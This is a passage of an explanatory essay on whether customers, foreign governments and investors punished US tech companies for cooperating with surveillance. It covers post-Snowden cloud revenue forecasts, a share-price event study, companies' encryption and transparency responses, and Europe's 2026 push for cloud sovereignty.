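Customers also can't react to cooperation they don't know about. The NSA collected phone records under court orders for seven years before Snowden revealed it, so no customer could have left Verizon in protest during that time. Fear of losing customers might therefore make a company more careful about work that is likely to become public, but give it little reason to refuse work that will probably stay secret. It might even make secrecy more attractive.

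The self-censorship that Marthews and Tucker found is a harm that the market does not correct. A student who decides not to read about dirty bombs is less informed, and so is a society where many people do the same. But the student still uses Google for everything else, so the company loses almost no revenue and has no commercial reason to object to the surveillance that frightened her.

A boycott can influence a company even if it soon fades, because executives have to respond before they know how long it will last. On 2 March, the day OpenAI announced its stricter wording, Claude was ahead in US downloads and ChatGPT received more than 5,000 one-star reviews.

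## Do business customers, foreign governments and investors react?

A business that keeps its records with a US cloud company, which rents out storage and computing power in its own data centres, has more to lose from American surveillance than most chatbot users, and it employs people to assess such risks. After Snowden's leaks, analysts therefore expected American companies to lose a great deal of foreign business, and some estimated how much.

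### The forecast of $35 billion

In August 2013, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, published the best-known forecast. Its analyst Daniel Castro estimated in *How Much Will PRISM Cost the U.S. Cloud Computing Industry?* (Castro, 2013) that US cloud providers would lose $21.5 billion to $35 billion from 2014 to 2016.

Castro began with market researchers' forecasts of cloud spending outside the United States. He assumed American companies' share of it would shrink anyway as foreign rivals grew, then subtracted a further loss due to PRISM. That loss reached 10 percent of the foreign market by 2016 in his low estimate and 20 percent in his high one.

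| | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud market outside the US | $75.9bn | $84.8bn | $113.9bn | |
| US share without PRISM | 85% | 80% | 75% | |
| US share, low estimate | 80% | 73% | 65% | |
| US share, high estimate | 80% | 70% | 55% | |
| Loss, low estimate | $3.8bn | $6.4bn | $11.4bn | $21.5bn |
| Loss, high estimate | $3.8bn | $8.5bn | $22.8bn | $35.0bn |

The arithmetic is sound, but the result depends almost entirely on the assumed 10 and 20 percent. Even under the high estimate, American companies' foreign cloud revenue would have stayed at around $60 billion a year instead of growing to $85 billion.

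Castro took his percentages from a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. *US tech firms losing business over PRISM* (2013) reports that the group polled its members online between 25 June and 9 July 2013, within weeks of the first leaks. Only 207 respondents lived outside the United States. Of these, 56 percent said their company was less likely to use an American provider, 31 percent reported no effect, and 10 percent had cancelled a project, according to SC Media's *Overseas companies reluctant to use U.S. cloud after Snowden NSA leaks*.

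The low estimate therefore depends heavily on about 21 people. A cancelled project may also be a tiny part of a company's spending, so if 10 percent of customers cancel one, the market has not necessarily shrunk by 10 percent. Castro admitted that the data were "still thin", and the Alliance had warned that its members did not represent the whole industry.

Six trade groups nevertheless cited the $35 billion in a letter asking the White House to reform surveillance. A Reuters story carried by Dawn quotes Ed Black, who led one of those groups, as saying that anybody who claims to have reliable figures "is making it up."

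James Staten, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, wrote in *The Cost of PRISM Will Be Larger Than ITIF Projects* that the loss could reach $180 billion. His estimate was higher than ITIF's mostly because he assumed that providers in other countries would also lose business as customers realised that their own governments spied too. He called the result a "scary picture but probably unrealistic" in the same article, but news reports often repeated the figure without this caveat.

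### What the companies actually lost

Forrester later surveyed customers and published a much lower estimate. *Government Spying Will Cost US Vendors Fewer Billions Than Initial Estimates* (Ferrara, 2015) estimates the loss at $47 billion over three years. This total is higher than ITIF's forecast, but it includes outsourcing, where a client hires another company to run its computer systems. Cloud services accounted for just over $500 million, less than a fortieth of ITIF's low estimate.

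The two firms defined the cloud differently. Castro used a world market of $148.8 billion for 2014, while Forrester counted $72 billion, according to the International Trade Administration's *2016 Top Markets Report Cloud Computing* (2016). If Forrester was right, Castro's low estimate would still be about 20 times too high even after halving it to allow for this difference.

Forrester surveyed 1,668 people who made technology decisions at companies outside the United States, more than the Alliance did. CloudWedge's *Forrester Releases Report on Impact of Snowden Revelations* reports that 26 percent had stopped or reduced spending on American internet services over security concerns. Only about a third of that group, or 9 percent of everyone surveyed, named spying by intelligence agencies as the main reason. These figures are still self-reported. Forrester's $47 billion is an estimate built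 from them, and nobody has added up the contracts that American companies lost.

Some losses are well documented. In June 2014 Germany's government said it would end a contract with Verizon, and an interior ministry spokesman cited the company's legal obligations to the NSA as one reason. Brazil dropped plans to use Microsoft's Outlook for government email, and India's Election Commission abandoned a project with Google. Capacity Media (2014), which collected these cases, also reported that Cisco, which makes networking equipment, blamed the NSA revelations for a 10 percent fall in its Chinese sales. That case is harder to interpret because the United States had restricted purchases from the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE, and China may have been retaliating.

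Smaller competitors benefited. Artmotion, a Swiss hosting company, reported that its revenue rose 45 percent in the month after the leaks, and Runbox, a Norwegian email service, gained 34 percent more customers in a year. Both were small enough to grow quickly without their American rivals noticing.

Meanwhile, the large American companies kept growing. Revenue from Microsoft's commercial cloud services rose 147 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2014, and use of Amazon's cloud rose by nearly 90 percent. This growth doesn't prove that they lost no business to distrust. If a company's foreign revenue would have doubled from $100 million to $200 million, but distrust reduced it to $180 million, the company would still report growth of 80 percent.

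Market share is a better test, because lost trust in American suppliers should increase foreign rivals' share even in a growing market. Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers' Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025) reports that European providers' share of their home market fell from 29 percent in 2017 to 15 percent in 2022 and has stayed about the same since. Amazon, Microsoft and Google now have 70 percent. The figures start too late to rule out a temporary loss for American suppliers between 2013 and 2016, but they are hard to reconcile with a lasting one.

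In 2015, ITIF's Castro and a colleague wrote that the losses would "likely far exceed" $35 billion, citing falling sales in China and new laws in several countries that made business harder for American companies. Castro said there was "no end in sight" to the losses (Groden, 2015, *NSA spying is going to cost the tech sector much more*). The forecast is very hard to check because it came with no new total or end date.

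The companies' own statements are also hard to rely on. In September 2013 Google told a court that news coverage was causing "substantial harm" to its reputation and business, while people at Google privately told Reuters they had seen little effect. Google wanted the court's permission to disclose more about government requests, so it had reason to emphasise the harm there and to play it down when speaking to investors or customers.

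### Did investors mark the shares down?

Investors who expect a disclosure to reduce a company's future profits can sell its shares the same day, without waiting for a contract to end. *NSA Revelations of Privacy Breaches* (Sinanaj, Cziesla and colleagues, 2015) tested whether investors reacted this way to 27 disclosures about individual companies, published between June 2013 and March 2014.

They could not simply check whether each share price fell, because the whole market might have fallen that day. They calculated an **abnormal return**, which is the share's actual return minus the return one would expect given what the market did:

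abnormal return = actual return − (*α* + *β* × index return)

Here *β* measures how strongly the share usually follows its market index, and *α* is its usual return when the index does not move. The researchers estimated both from the 150 trading days before the three-day period they studied. Suppose a share with an *α* of zero and a *β* of 1.2 rises 0.9 percent on a day when the index rises 1 percent. The expected rise is 1.2 percent, so the abnormal return is −0.3 percent.

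The table gives the average results. The *p*-value is the probability of an average at least this negative if the disclosures had no effect, so a small value is evidence of a real fall. The second test makes fewer assumptions about how returns vary, which matters because these returns did not follow a bell curve.

| Period | Average abnormal return | *p*, t-test | *p*, Wilcoxon test |
|---|---|---|---|
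| Day before | −0.248% | 0.164 | 0.089 |
| Day of the disclosure | −0.273% | 0.169 | 0.289 |
| Day after | +0.118% | 0.650 | 0.876 |
| Day before and day of disclosure | −0.521% | 0.037 | 0.064 |
| All three days | −0.403% | 0.170 | 0.357 |

On the day of the disclosure, shares did about 0.27 percent worse than expected, but a difference of that size could easily be chance. The two-day result is statistically significant at the 5 percent level on one test and at the looser 10 percent level on the other. The three-day result is not significant.

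The paper's conclusion is stronger than this. It states that the disclosures reduced the companies' market value and that the cumulative returns "over the event window" clearly show it. But neither test found a significant effect over the full three-day event window.

Even the two-day result is doubtful. Nearly half of the fall came the day before the news. Sinanaj and colleagues suggest that information leaked early or that time zones made the dates imprecise, which is possible. The 27 disclosures also fell on only 12 dates, six of them on 30 December 2013, so one bad day for technology shares could affect several results. The list includes Huawei, whose shares do not trade on any exchange, and it counts LinkedIn twice within eleven weeks despite a rule that required 150 trading days between events.

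The study also can't show how investors view cooperation, because many of the companies had not cooperated. The Brazilian oil company Petrobras and the Belgian telephone company Belgacom, for instance, were targets of the spying.

There may have been a small effect, since 27 cases are too few to detect one reliably. For a company worth $100 billion, a fall of 0.27 percent is about $270 million. But investors could have believed ITIF's forecast and still hardly reacted, because cloud services were a small part of most of these companies' business in 2013.

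### How companies tried to win customers back

Google and Microsoft began to encrypt more of the data sent between their customers and their data centres, and between the data centres themselves. This protects the data from an agency that taps a cable without the company's help, but not from a Section 702 directive, because the company holds the keys and can decrypt the data when the government asks.

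Customers get more protection if they encrypt the data themselves and keep the keys, because the company then has nothing readable to hand over. This works well for stored files, but less well when the company's computers must process the data. Apple did something similar for phones in 2014, when it began encrypting iPhones by default in a way it could not undo. That is why the FBI needed Apple to write new software in the San Bernardino case.

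Encryption has the best evidence of success. In Forrester's *PRISM’s Business Impact*, more than 90 percent of those surveyed said the leaks had increased the use of encryption, while fewer than a third of non-US companies had moved data away from American partners. Forrester concluded that customers had protected their data instead of leaving. That is plausible, but Forrester did not compare customers who used encryption with similar ones who did not, so some who used it might have stayed without it.

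Companies publish transparency reports that show customers how often governments ask for data. Several companies went to the FISA court in 2013 for permission to include national security demands, and a settlement in January 2014 let them publish the numbers in ranges. With the widest ranges, a company that received three orders and one that received 900 could both report "0–999", so customers could learn only the rough scale of the demands.

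Twitter sued for the right to publish the exact number of national security requests it received, and lost in a federal appeals court in 2023. Microsoft had more success with a 2016 lawsuit over orders that barred it from telling customers when the government had demanded their data. It had received nearly 2,600 such orders in 18 months, and more than two-thirds had no end date. The Justice Department tightened its rules on these orders the next year, and Microsoft dropped the case. Its customers gained protection, but there is no good evidence that the lawsuit won back any who had left.

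**Data centres abroad** were a more expensive response. Microsoft offered to keep foreign customers' data outside the United States, and IBM planned 15 new data centres worldwide. Microsoft won a case against the US government in 2016 over emails stored in Dublin, but in 2018 Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which lets US authorities demand data from American providers wherever they keep it.

Surveys also suggest that Snowden's leaks did not create the distrust. In November 2012, 48 percent of respondents to a poll by Lieberman Software, a security company, said fear of government snooping discouraged them from using the cloud. In a poll for the same company in March 2014, nine months after the first leaks, a third said they kept corporate data out of the cloud for that reason. The questions differed and Lieberman sold security products, so the apparent fall may mean little. Many customers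 may have distrusted the cloud companies all along and bought the service because it was cheap and worked well, so the companies' later growth does not show that their promises restored trust.

### Europe looks for other suppliers

In 2025 and 2026, European governments began to act on worries they had mostly just discussed before. In April 2026 the European Commission awarded four European-led groups cloud contracts worth up to €180 million over six years, as The News International's *EU gains momentum in push for cloud sovereignty* (2026) reported. The Dutch government signed an agreement with one of the winners, StackIT of Germany.

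In July, Ireland postponed a Microsoft contract worth about €1 billion during a debate about dependence on American suppliers, according to ServerNews' *Ирландия приостановила тендер с Microsoft на €1 млрд* (2026). France is giving up Microsoft Teams, according to Stenlund's *Frankrike gör sig av med Microsoft Teams efter kontrovers* (2026). Switzerland is testing alternatives to Microsoft's office software on about 3,000 government workstations (Wilson, 2026, *Switzerland wants to ditch Microsoft 365*).

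The Commission wants to make such choices systematic. On 3 June 2026 it proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act, which would require EU governments to assess the risks of their cloud services and choose suppliers to match. Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement* describes four levels of assurance:

1. The infrastructure is in the EU.
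2. The supplier can show that it is independent of countries outside the EU.
3. The supplier also meets rules on European ownership, control and staff.
4. The whole supply chain is transparent and free of outside interference.

An American company can meet the first level by building a data centre in Frankfurt. The higher levels are much harder to meet because the CLOUD Act still applies to the company. Tech Times' *EU Tech Sovereignty Laws Target Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud* (2026) argues that no US provider could legally meet the standards.

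These reactions are still small compared with the market. The Commission's contracts are worth at most €30 million a year, about 0.05 percent of the €61 billion that Europeans spent on cloud services in 2024. The proposed law has not taken effect, and a postponed contract may still go to Microsoft. Digitale Gesellschaft, a Swiss campaign group, warns in *Daten und Geld des Bundes drohen wieder an die US-Hyperscaler zu gehen* (2026) that American companies may win most of Switzerland's new government cloud, because the tender excludes suppliers with too little revenue. Amazon, Microsoft and Google raised their combined share of the worldwide cloud market from 61 to 63 percent in two years, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends*.

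### Surveillance, disconnection and trade

Europeans have at least two reasons for these moves besides delayed punishment for PRISM. A hospital in Denmark, for example, might worry that US agencies will read its patients' files, or that Washington will order its supplier to switch off the service. Its government might simply want the money to go to a European company. Different measures address each concern.

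| Concern | What would help | What would not |
|---|---|---|
| US agencies read the data | Keys that only the hospital holds, or a supplier outside US control | A data centre in Denmark that an American company controls |
| Washington cuts off the service | Software that runs without the supplier, or a second supplier | Encryption |
| Europe lacks its own industry | Buying from European companies | Any promise by an American company |

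Fear of losing access seems to have driven the recent change more than fear of surveillance. Reuters attributed it to President Trump's return to office, restrictions on access to some technologies, and cloud failures. IT之家's *欧洲加速摆脱美国云服务依赖* (2026), a summary of the same Reuters report, quotes executives who mentioned the International Criminal Court's loss of access to Microsoft services and export limits on AI models. Markus Noga, chief technology officer of the German cloud company IONOS, said the real value of sovereignty was that customers didn't have to fear someone turning off their service.

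The AI restriction affected customers far beyond Europe. On 12 June 2026, the day Section 702 lapsed, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government was worried about jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safety rules. Anthropic took both models offline for everyone, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) and DW.

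Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, responded that a nation dependent on others for technology "can be unplugged overnight", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. The law professor Théodore Christakis disagreed with the talk of a "kill switch", arguing in *The Anthropic episode* (Christakis, 2026) that the order may have reflected a real security concern or a misguided response to one, but was not a deliberate move against Europe. He may well be right about the motive, but a hospital that depended on the model would have lost it whatever the motive was.

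Europe had commercial reasons to promote its own cloud industry before Snowden's leaks or Trump's return. Castro quotes a 2012 European Commission document describing its cloud strategy as "building a new industry, and better competing against the United States". In 2011 the head of T-Systems, part of Deutsche Telekom, was promoting a German or European cloud certificate that would favour companies like his. In 2026 another T-Systems executive was among those who told Reuters that sovereignty had become a real factor in purchasing. These companies may be right about the risk, but they also profit from customers' concern about it.

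European governments still accept some American technology, which suggests that they are not merely protecting local industry. S3NS, a joint venture between Google and the French defence company Thales, has a place in the Commission's €180 million programme and holds a French security certificate that allows it to handle sensitive government data. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Die EU sucht die digitale Souveränität*, likewise notes that the EU's plans do not rule out American companies.

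In October 2026 Microsoft expanded a service that lets customers hold their own encryption keys and run its software disconnected from the internet, with European oversight of its operators. This addresses both security concerns better than the data centres of 2014 did. Frontier Research's *Microsoft Is Putting Borders Back in the Cloud* (2026) points out that customers can control how a system runs and still depend on its supplier. For instance, a disconnected system will keep working after a cut-off, but it will eventually need updates.

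### Why refusing doesn't win these customers

European buyers judge American suppliers mostly by the laws those suppliers must obey rather than by each company's choices. In 2013 analysts expected Snowden's leaks to hurt Amazon, although the documents did not name it. In 2026 Anthropic's foreign customers were the ones who lost access to its models, even though the company had refused the Pentagon's terms at great harm to itself.

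A single company gains little foreign business by turning down a voluntary surveillance contract, because a German ministry would still worry about the CLOUD Act and Section 702. If it accepts and the work becomes public, its American competitors share the damage to the industry's reputation. Companies therefore have a stronger commercial reason to lobby together for tighter surveillance laws than to refuse such contracts individually. Google, Microsoft, Apple, Facebook and four others campaigned for such laws after Snowden's leaks, and Google still signed its classified contract with the Pentagon in 2026.
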